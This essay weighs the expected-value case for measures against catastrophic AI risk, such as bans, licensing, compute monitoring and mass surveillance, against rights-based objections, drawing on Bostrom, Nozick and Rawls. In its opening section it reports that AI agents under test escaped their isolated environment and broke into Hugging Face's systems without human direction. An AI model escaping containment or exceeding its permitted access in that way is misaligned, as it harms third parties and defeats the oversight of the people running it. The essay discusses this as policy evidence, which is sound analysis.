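# Rights-based limits on the means of preventing catastrophic AI risk

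## The measures in dispute and the expected-value case for them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or even human extinction. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed ways of lowering it, and many of these would restrict what people may do, publish or keep private. Defenders usually point to how much is at stake. The rights-based objection is that a measure can wrong the people subject to it, however large its expected benefit.

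One of the measures in dispute is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In a statement published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compared AI development to a race towards a cliff and rested his case on "the future of humanity". The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new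 bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Critics objected within days. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), called the thinking behind the ban authoritarian and said it amounted to an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. Del Schlangen's objection, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is narrower and probably harder to answer. The ban covers building, possessing or funding any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models have. Someone could therefore face prison over a system that has hurt nobody, on the ground that a later system might.

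Some evidence supports the fear behind the bill. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human had directed the actions. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, although OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems for days at a time, but it falls far short of evidence about extinction. Still, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really,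 really badly" at 1 in 4. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports his estimate and a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Models, weights, training and compute

The AI models at issue are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and very little from rules written by a programmer. Training sets these weights. The developer starts with weights that produce gibberish and has the model repeatedly predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. After enough repetitions, the model can translate, write software and answer questions. Further training can turn it into an agent,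 which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. The chips and data centres on which models train and run are called compute.

Training the most capable models takes specialised chips in quantities that are hard to hide, so a government can look for the chips to find out who is training one. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. They can often also remove its safeguards with a little more training. If the developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies.

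*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based an early case for regulation on this difficulty and two others. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, before its makers have thought to test for them, and a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is widely available. If that is right, waiting for someone to do harm and then punishing them is a poor strategy. The authorities would have to act early, which puts pressure on rights because it affects people who have done nothing wrong, most of whom never will.

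### Six kinds of measure

The most sweeping proposal is to monitor whole populations so that the authorities can catch the few people who would build or use a destructive technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has sketched a version of it. States already run mass surveillance for other purposes, but population-wide monitoring to prevent an AI catastrophe has only been proposed.

Monitoring of chips and cloud services has got further. Governments would track where advanced chips go, inspect data centres and impose know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to identify their customers and sometimes report them. The United States already has export controls on chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to tighten them. Continuous monitoring of what the chips are computing is still largely a proposal.

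Research secrecy means keeping dangerous findings unpublished, or forbidding the research that would produce them. AI companies already withhold a great deal as trade secrets. A state ban on whole lines of research into better training methods would be new, as would an order stopping an independent academic from publishing.

Limits on open-weight models would stop developers from publishing the weights of systems above some level of danger. Companies choose to keep their most valuable weights private, but a general legal ban on releasing dangerous weights is so far only a proposal.

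Licensing would require a developer to get permission before releasing an advanced model, or even before training it. The United States currently has a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, which President Trump created by executive order in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Bills now in Congress would go further, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the licensing scheme in one of them would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

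Vetting laboratory staff covers background checks, monitoring of work computers and messages, and restrictions on who may handle the model weights. Employers with valuable secrets already do some of this. Under the proposals, governments would require these measures or carry them out themselves.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list most of these measures and grade how ready the technology is for each. They include measures that reach far into private life, such as limits on sales of personal computers and gaming processors (which they hope will prove unnecessary), surveillance of researchers' computers, and tracking of key researchers' location and affiliation to make sure that they have not joined a secret project. Tracking researchers and restricting open release are both graded "high", meaning that there is no technical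 obstacle. Automated auditors, which could catch forbidden work while preserving privacy, are graded "low", as are chips that can report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. A government that acted quickly would therefore have some of the most intrusive tools available before several of the less intrusive ones had been developed.

### The expected-value argument

Why would anyone accept such measures? Bostrom gave the underlying argument its best-known form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It begins with a claim about how bad the worst outcome is. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, either ends humanity early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential, so the loss includes all the people who would have lived afterwards. He puts a deliberately low figure on them. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports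 a billion people at a time, each living about a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶,

or ten thousand trillion. The argument also assumes that a life counts for as much in the distant future as it does now.

The argument handles uncertainty by using expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this rule, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change too small for anyone to detect, is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that people who want to do good should make reducing existential risk a high priority. He offers this as a rule of thumb and allows that there are other moral ends.

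Bostrom's figures support a ban or a surveillance programme only if two further premises hold. The first is the factual claim that AI contributes a real share of the danger and that the measure would reduce it by a worthwhile amount. The second is the moral claim that people should choose whichever measure has the highest expected value, weighing lost privacy or suppressed speech like any other harm. Most of the dispute about rights concerns the moral premise, which someone could reject while accepting all of Bostrom's figures and spending a career on AI safety.

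The case also holds if only people now alive are counted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion of them, and that some measure would cut this chance by a tenth, to 0.9%. Expected deaths fall from 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion) to 72 million (0.009 × 8 billion). The measure saves 8 million lives in expectation, although the chance that it makes any difference is 1 in 1,000, in which case it saves everyone.

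If the measure watches all 8 billion people, it saves one expected life for every thousand people watched. To cancel that benefit, surveillance would have to be as bad for each person as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and many people would accept a lot of surveillance to avoid that risk. If the measure covers only 10,000 laboratory employees, it saves 800 expected lives for each employee watched. The expected-value calculation would then justify reading all of an employee's messages and following her home. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in place of the 8 billion, the expected lives saved rise from 8 million to ten trillion, and it is hard to think of any intrusion that would outweigh them.

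But the result is only as reliable as its inputs. If Amodei's "really, really badly" meant that everyone dies, which he did not say, cutting his 1 in 4 chance by a tenth would save 200 million lives in expectation. If the true chance is one in a million, the same proportional cut would save 800, and most people would find it absurd to watch the whole world for that. No one has measured the chance. The figures people cite are careful guesses, and how much a given measure would reduce the chance is also a guess.

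### The practical objection and the rights objection

Critics of these measures tend to conflate two objections. The practical objection accepts that expected value should decide but disputes the estimates: the measure would fail, cost more than its defenders admit, or be abused by officials. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* raises this objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, citing doubts about Washington's competence and the risk that the regulator would become political. Abuse can even cancel or reverse a measure's expected benefit. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to build the capacity for a halt, include authoritarian rule entrenched by AI surveillance among the dangers a halt should prevent. Suppose a monitoring system lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount. Bostrom's definition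 of existential risk includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so the system may not reduce existential risk at all.

There is also a mathematical version of the objection to the enormous numbers. If every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. The centuries that survival secures, including this one, are worth v/r in expectation, because each later one arrives only if humanity has survived all those before it. The product of the two is fv, which does not depend on r. Even eliminating this century's risk (f = 1) would then be worth just one century. If each century is instead worth v more than the last, the answer becomes fv/r, which at a risk of 20% per century is at most five times the value of the present one. The astronomical figures return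 if the danger is temporary and later centuries are much safer, so a defender of the argument has to believe that too. The objection does not affect the 8 million in the worked example, because they are people already alive.

The rights objection can hold even if the expected-value calculation is correct. If the programme lowered the risk by exactly the promised amount, and the laboratory employee's data were never leaked or misused by officials, the practical objection would no longer apply. Under the rights objection, the programme may still wrong her, because she has done nothing to invite suspicion and never agreed to it, and the state is not entitled to read what she writes to her friends just because doing so would be useful. Another reason to doubt that the calculation is sufficient is that it would equally justify a measure certain to kill 7 million innocent people if the measure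 saved 8 million in expectation, which few defenders of AI regulation would accept.

Her case suggests a rough way of sorting objections, which is to assume that the measure works and nobody abuses it, then see which objections still apply. The R Street Institute objects to the Sanders-Casar bill on grounds of innovation, economic growth, national security and freedom of speech. A large enough benefit would outweigh lost growth. The same could be true of the speech objection if the worry is that research will suffer, but the objection could also be that people are entitled to publish even when their silence would be safer. Schlangen's objection to punishing people for what a future system might do still applies, largely unchanged, under these assumptions.

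Defenders can also appeal to rights. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that targeted oversight now would spare everyone much more invasive controls after dangerous systems have spread. That may be true, but this is still a comparison of totals, with intrusions counted instead of lives, and a person under surveillance today can ask why she should lose her privacy to protect other people's later.

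The practical facts still matter to someone who takes her side. Most people who believe in a right to privacy also think it can give way when enough is at stake, and in those cases it matters a great deal whether the measure works. A monitoring scheme that any competent group could evade would intrude on everyone else with no benefit. The prospect of abuse makes the benefit doubtful. It also means that people live under a power officials could turn on them at will, which some would call a wrong even if officials never use it.

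## What it means for a right to limit a protective measure

A moral right is a claim that one person has against others, whether or not the law recognises it. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink 2023) concentrates on claims that give other people or institutions a duty to treat the holder in some ways and not in others. If a laboratory employee has a moral right to privacy, which some philosophers would dispute, the government has a duty not to read her messages. She can release the government from that duty by agreeing to be monitored.

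### Infringing a right and violating it

Suppose a man's wife collapses at home and no ambulance can come for an hour. His neighbour is away, so he takes her car without asking and drives his wife to the hospital. He has infringed his neighbour's right to her car, meaning that he acted against it, but few people would say that he violated it, meaning that he acted against it wrongly. If he had taken the car to get to the cinema, he would also have violated her right. The distinction comes mainly from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave her fullest account of rights in *The Realm of Rights* (1990).

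The man still owes his neighbour an explanation and some petrol. Thomson's view makes sense of this, because she treats rights as factors that other considerations can outweigh. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* contrasts this with Russ Shafer-Landau's view that rights have built-in limits. If the neighbour's right never covered emergencies, the man did not act against it, and it is harder to see why he owes her anything, although he might out of fairness. Similarly, if the government had good enough reason to read the laboratory employee's messages, then on Thomson's view it would still owe her something, perhaps an explanation, compensation for any harm, and an end to the monitoring once the danger had passed.

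The word "right" is also ambiguous. Someone who claims that nobody has a right to privacy when extinction is at stake could mean that privacy no longer counts for anything, or only that it is outweighed. Brink thinks both uses of the word are legitimate. A right can be a weighty consideration in an argument or the verdict the argument reaches. But someone who cites a right as a reason against surveillance has to mean the consideration, because citing the verdict would be circular.

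### How strong the objection can be

The objection is strongest if the right is absolute, so that no benefit could justify violating it. Robert Nozick came close to this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called rights side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of A, who can stop W from murdering three people only by killing B, who is innocent. Nozick held that A must not kill B, even though W will then violate three people's rights and A would have violated only one person's.

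Nozick based side constraints on the fact that people are separate. A patient who endures the dentist's drill to avoid a later toothache suffers the pain and also gets the benefit. But if the state sacrifices one person for others, Nozick argued, that person loses, the others gain, and there is no larger being whose gain makes up for the loss. A utilitarian can reply that no such being is needed, because it makes sense to minimize suffering whoever bears it. Nozick also left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints still hold when violating one is the only way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction would surely qualify, so even Nozick doesn't clearly support an absolute bar on violating side constraints to prevent it.

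An absolute right to privacy is hard to believe in. If reading one private letter were certain to save 8 billion people, hardly anyone would leave it sealed. Absolute rights not to be tortured or killed are more plausible, but most of the proposed AI measures involve neither torture nor killing.

A more moderate position, the threshold view, is that a right holds until the harm averted is great enough. Brink's example is a surgeon who could save two patients by killing a third. On the threshold view, it is wrong for her to do so, but killing one innocent person to save an enormous number may still be permissible. The threshold presumably depends on the right, since it should take far fewer lives to justify reading someone's email than to justify killing him.

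A rights objection can also demand special justification. It then requires a much better reason than a net benefit, but does not set a fixed amount of harm that must be at stake. Ronald Dworkin's description of rights as trumps roughly fits this view. He meant that a right defeats appeals to majority preferences or collective goals, but he accepted that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe or to protect the rights of others. He wanted to exclude more ordinary reasons. For example, slightly faster economic growth would not justify censoring a researcher, even if everyone else's gains added up to more than her loss.

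### Is any threshold arbitrary?

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has attacked the threshold view because its defenders seem unable to justify any particular number. For example, they would have to explain why the state may torture one person to save a thousand people but not to save 999. Alexander also noticed the odd consequence that rescuers who are one life short of the threshold could put one more person in danger and would then be allowed to torture their victim to save everybody.

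His deeper complaint is that thresholds do not belong in a theory of rights. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in a 2018 collection edited by Heidi Hurd, Michael Moore describes the worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added only to save the theory from terrible counterexamples. If B's life is not available for use by three people who need it, it is unclear why it should be available to a million.

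In earlier work, Moore answered the puzzle about numbers by comparing it to the old question of how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the exact stone at which a few stones become a heap, but there are still heaps. Likewise, saving two people can be too little to justify torture and saving a city can be enough, even if nobody can say where the change occurs. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection that thresholds are foreign to the theory. Moore replies that this objection depends on how one understands a more basic issue about rights and duties.

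Brink raises one such issue in a footnote, where he is unsure whether Nozick thought that rights outweigh the reasons for promoting good results or cancel them. If a right cancels those reasons, a million lives count for as little as three, and a threshold really would be an arbitrary addition. If the right only outweighs them, they still have force, and it would be strange if they could never become strong enough to override it.

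*Heaven*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, offers a different defence, in which catastrophe is a distinct concept that covers extreme situations where the usual categories of right and wrong no longer apply. A person can then accept that rights give way in a catastrophe while denying that they were only ever a matter of degree. This defence is difficult to apply to AI policy because governments would be acting while catastrophe is still only a possibility.

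### When the catastrophe is only a chance

If AI were certain to kill everyone unless the government read some employees' messages, the exact threshold would hardly matter, because eight billion deaths is above any figure that anyone would seriously propose. The threshold is harder to apply when it has to be compared with a probability of deaths.

The obvious way to decide when a right gives way is to count expected lives, but the result can depend on a guess. Suppose a programme may read an employee's private messages only if this saves at least a million expected lives. If it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, it saves 800,000 expected lives, so the right stands. If it removes a 1 in 5,000 chance, it saves 1.6 million, so the right gives way. The tipping point is 1 in 8,000, and no one can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000.

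Whether the employee's objection is decisive depends on guesses about both the original chance of extinction and how much the programme would reduce it, because few programmes would remove the whole danger. A programme that cuts the chance by a tenth saves a million expected lives only if the original chance was at least 1 in 800. The employee would therefore have a decisive objection if the official put the chance at one in a million, but not if the official read Amodei's 1 in 4 as a chance of extinction.

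Counting future people makes the threshold easier to meet. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a programme needs to lower the chance of extinction by only one in ten billion to save a million expected lives (10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰). Supporters of almost any measure could give some account of how it would do that. In practice, the threshold view would then permit nearly everything that the plain expected-value argument recommends.

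The answer can also depend on whether measures are assessed separately or together. Imagine ten programmes, each of which intrudes in a different way and removes a separate 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. Each saves 400,000 expected lives, which is below the threshold, so none may go ahead. If a minister combines them into one bill, it saves 4 million expected lives, which is above the threshold, so all ten may go ahead. A defender of the threshold view could reply that the combined bill intrudes more and should face a higher threshold. That is reasonable, but if the threshold rises in proportion to the intrusion, the theory starts to look like ordinary weighing that gives rights extra weight.

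Requiring that a catastrophe be likely, instead of counting expected lives, would stop guesses about small probabilities from mattering, but it would get priorities backwards. The state could infringe rights to avert a 60% chance of 1.5 million deaths, which means 900,000 expected deaths. It couldn't do so to avert a 10% chance that everyone dies, which isn't likely in the ordinary sense but means 800 million expected deaths.

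Requiring that the catastrophe be imminent has a different drawback. The police can wait until they hear screams before they break down a door, because there is usually still time to help. With AI there may not be time, since nobody can recall copied weights or undo an extinction. A looser requirement could allow action at the last good opportunity, even if the catastrophe is years away. This is more sensible, but somebody then has to guess when that opportunity is, and frightened people tend to think it is now.

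The demand for evidence that other people can check seems worth keeping. The Hugging Face break-in is such evidence because it gave outside researchers something to examine. It supports closer monitoring of AI agents during tests much better than it supports tracking where researchers go at weekends. A government that had to produce such evidence could not override a right merely by citing a larger number. Anyone who adopts this rule should admit that it would not stop a danger that gave no warning.

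### Whose liberty, and whose safety?

Politicians often describe these decisions as striking a balance between liberty and security. Jeremy Waldron criticised that image in a 2003 article, when governments were expanding their powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that the people who lose liberty may not be the people who gain safety. A majority can become a little safer because the police detain or search members of a minority. Waldron also doubted that reducing liberty reliably increases safety, and pointed out that a stronger state is itself something to fear.

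His question distinguishes between AI measures that expected-value arithmetic treats alike. If the programme that lowers everyone's chance of dying from 1% to 0.9% monitors the whole population equally, each person gives up some privacy and gets the same reduction in risk. This is fairly close to Nozick's patient at the dentist, except that nobody has asked these people whether they agree. If the programme monitors only 10,000 laboratory employees, they get the same reduction as everyone else but give up far more privacy. They can reasonably ask why they should have to give up so much more. The total number of lives saved doesn't answer that question, though there may be a good answer, for instance that they chose to work with dangerous systems.

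Even a universal programme would probably burden some people more than others. Analysts cannot read everything, so they would have to choose whom to examine closely, and a researcher born in a rival country might get much more scrutiny than her colleagues.

Tamar Meisels shares Waldron's doubts about balancing liberty against security but reaches a conclusion less favorable to liberty. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, she argues from the idea of a social contract, an imagined agreement to set up a state. People make this agreement for the sake of security, and nobody can enjoy liberty without being safe, so she concludes that the two are not rival goods to be weighed against each other. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the similar idea that rights might be worth nothing without security.

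Liberty requires some security, since people must be alive to exercise their rights. But they exercise those rights every day without being perfectly safe. The need for some security therefore does not show that every further gain in security justifies the liberty lost to achieve it.

### Would people agree in advance?

If everyone would have agreed to a measure beforehand, it is harder for anyone to complain of being used. John Rawls's original position is the best-known device for thinking about such agreements. In it, imagined parties choose the basic principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which covers the right to vote and to stand for office.

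Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that the parties have some reason to drop the requirement of equal political liberty. The parties must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and no generation wants its predecessors to have been careless about extinction. The parties also know the general facts about politics, which Porter and Gibbons think include widespread ignorance and irrationality among voters and a habit among elected politicians of neglecting anything beyond the next election. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always does best at reducing existential risk, which gives the parties a reason to let societies experiment with other systems.

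Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that any other system would do better than democracy, or that the parties should drop democracy all things considered. Their argument leaves the other basic rights in place, including liberty of conscience. But they add that if other requirements of Rawls's theory also get in the way of reducing existential risk, the parties may have reason to reject those too. Someone could easily extend this reasoning to privacy or the freedom to publish.

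Extending the argument raises several problems. One is that its condition is very easy to meet. It is doubtful that privacy always minimises existential risk, but the same is true of private cars, university libraries and weekends. If that doubt gives the parties some reason to drop a right, it gives them some reason to drop practically all of them, so a defender of the argument has to show that the reason is strong. The parties would also have to weigh the danger of permanent tyranny, which Porter and Gibbons themselves count as an existential catastrophe and which rights against surveillance help to prevent.

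Rawls allowed the parties to rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons accept this restriction, and they list AI with the wrong values among the dangers whose status people still dispute. Their own argument doesn't depend on AI, because nuclear war and asteroids are enough to make existential risk a concern. But an argument for monitoring AI researchers has to rely on the danger from AI, so it is harder to make under Rawls's restriction.

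Porter and Gibbons also address the objection that voters can be wise as a group even if they are ignorant individually. They answer that this works only if voters are reasonably competent to begin with. They doubt that reforms such as an ombudsman for future generations would be enough, since a badly informed public could be just as wrong about the distant future as about next year. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari dispute Schmidt and Barrett's claim that institutions built to protect the far future are compatible with democracy. They argue that these institutions would need powers that voters could not remove, which is undemocratic. Porter and Gibbons could agree with much of that and still think some loss of democracy worth considering.

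A more general worry is that imagined consent, if it rests on self-interest, may just be expected-value reasoning again. Suppose people knew only that they would be one of 8 billion. Their chance of being among the 10,000 monitored employees would be 1 in 800,000, and the programme would lower their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. They would agree to it, but by the same arithmetic they would also agree to kill the 10,000 if that had the same effect. Rawls tried to prevent this kind of result by having the parties give most weight to the worst position they might end up in. Nozick, who wrote that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on", distrusted appeals to consent that nobody had actually given, and the employee could likewise object that she was never asked.

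### The rights of people in danger

Defenders of strong measures can reply, without appealing to expected value, that the people an AI catastrophe would kill also have rights, and that the right to life is at least as important as the right to privacy. On this view, a critic who defends the privacy of the employee's messages but overlooks everyone else's right to life has chosen one set of rights over another.

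A supporter of side constraints can accept that everyone has a right to life. If A refuses to kill B, he does not deny that W's three victims have rights, and W is the one who violates them. Nozick went further and held that a right not to be killed does not include a right to be protected by other people, which a person has to acquire separately, usually by contract. Most people would find that too harsh, and states have legal duties to protect life. But a duty to protect can have limits on the means. A hospital has a duty to treat a patient whose kidneys have failed, but it may not take a kidney from an unwilling visitor. The visitor's refusal does not mean that the patient's life is worth less than his.

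The defender's reply is much stronger when a measure targets the people who create the danger. Unlike the visitor in the corridor, a company that trains a system which might kill others is imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it, and when the state stops the company, it protects those people from a threat to their rights. The employee is in between, because she works on the system but may have done nothing to make it less safe. When the state searches the computers of members of the public in case they are hiding a dangerous model, nearly everyone it searches is a bystander.

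## Surveillance of everyone to stop a destructive few

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for watching bystanders. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck because he doesn't think technology policy has been especially careful or wise, and he adds that nobody can put a ball back.

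Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb could be made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked his colleagues not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have left many unemployed physicists wondering why the government had imposed it, and no police force could have collected all the glass. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen destroy many cities, and the authorities respond with informers, raids on homes and on-the-spot executions.

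### How the argument works

The first premise is Bostrom's hypothesis that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

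The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. This is a guess, although he mentions that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

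Whether such people could devastate civilisation depends on how hard the technology is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

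Bostrom next rules out the alternatives. Secrecy is at best a stopgap, because somebody else can make the same discovery. Controlling materials fails if the materials are everywhere, like glass. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Stopping all technological progress would be close to impossible, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this doesn't help if the protection never arrives.

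Bostrom also considers changing people's motives but expects little from it. A new technology might let an ordinary person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold increase as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be one, hundreds, or thousands. Halving the apocalyptic residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the old total and all of it. Since halving is about 0.3 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), that interval covers only 5% to 10% of a range of three to six steps, which matches his estimate of how much the risk would fall.

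Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

Bostrom sets these measures aside as general solutions, but each would work against some black balls, and he suggests starting with several of them, including background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment. An opponent of universal surveillance can argue that a combination of partial measures might remove most of the danger, and that nobody has shown the remaining danger to be large enough to justify watching everyone. Bostrom answers that such measures cover only special cases and may not last.

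Defences such as vaccines get little attention in the argument, partly because of how he defines his terms. A new germ does not count as a black ball if an affordable vaccine would contain the damage. That definition is fair for a thought experiment, but in practice a government could not know it was facing a black ball until it knew how well the defences would work.

### The High-tech Panopticon

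Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate very intensive surveillance. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast, round-the-clock office where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

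People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. The officers are constantly monitored too. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian names are intentional.

He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring all 8 billion people in the world would take about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't claim that anyone could do it so cheaply now. He thinks that at that price the system would plausibly pay for itself even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because countries would spend less on police, courts and prisons.

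A government without such a system might try something cruder. Bostrom mentions locking people up in advance whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He predicts that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That is nearly the same policy, since jailing people who each have a 1% chance of being a plotter means jailing, on average, 99 innocent people for every guilty one. He also mentions milder versions, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment, or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

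Bostrom explicitly offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments for and against surveillance, and his prediction about public support is not a recommendation. He gives little space to the drawbacks because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a considerable reason in favour of surveillance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

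Bostrom comes closest to a verdict when he imagines a germ so dangerous that a single malicious use could kill billions. He says it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse. A state that refused to adopt those means because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. This is a judgement about rights, but it applies only if such a germ exists. Bostrom would let a state use some other mechanism if it were almost perfectly reliable.

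It is natural in an expected-value calculation for a reason to strengthen in proportion to a probability, but this fits less well with the threshold view, on which privacy gives way only when enough is at stake. On that view, a 1% chance that the urn contains a black ball might justify no intrusion at all, rather than a hundredth of the intrusion that certainty would justify.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

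Even very accurate surveillance software could flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, which makes 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and the software catches all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. With an error rate of 0.01%, it would still flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter.

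An alarm from the first version of the software would not be enough to jail anyone even under the 1% rule, one of the harshest that Bostrom mentions. The software is right about all of the guilty people and 99.9% of the innocent ones, but a person it flags has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a plotter, a tenth of what the rule requires. If plotters are rarer than Bostrom thinks, say one person in a hundred million, there are 80 in the world and 100,000 false alarms for each of them.

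These figures assume that the software assesses each person once, but the tag would assess its wearer all day. If it made a new decision every day, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 31% of innocent people would set it off at least once a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31). Keeping the yearly figure at 0.01% would require no more than about one false alarm per 3.65 million days of monitoring innocent people.

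The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the Panopticon, an officer usually just looks at the feed and perhaps asks a question. If the officers cleared 99% of the innocent people and let no plotters go, the first 8 million false alarms would shrink to 80,000, or ten per plotter. Bostrom also suggests showing each suspicious feed, anonymized, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. With 8 million alarms a day, this would require 800 million daily viewings, so the average person would have to watch a stranger about once every ten days. That chore seems bearable, but it means a large part of the world's population would regularly spy on the rest.

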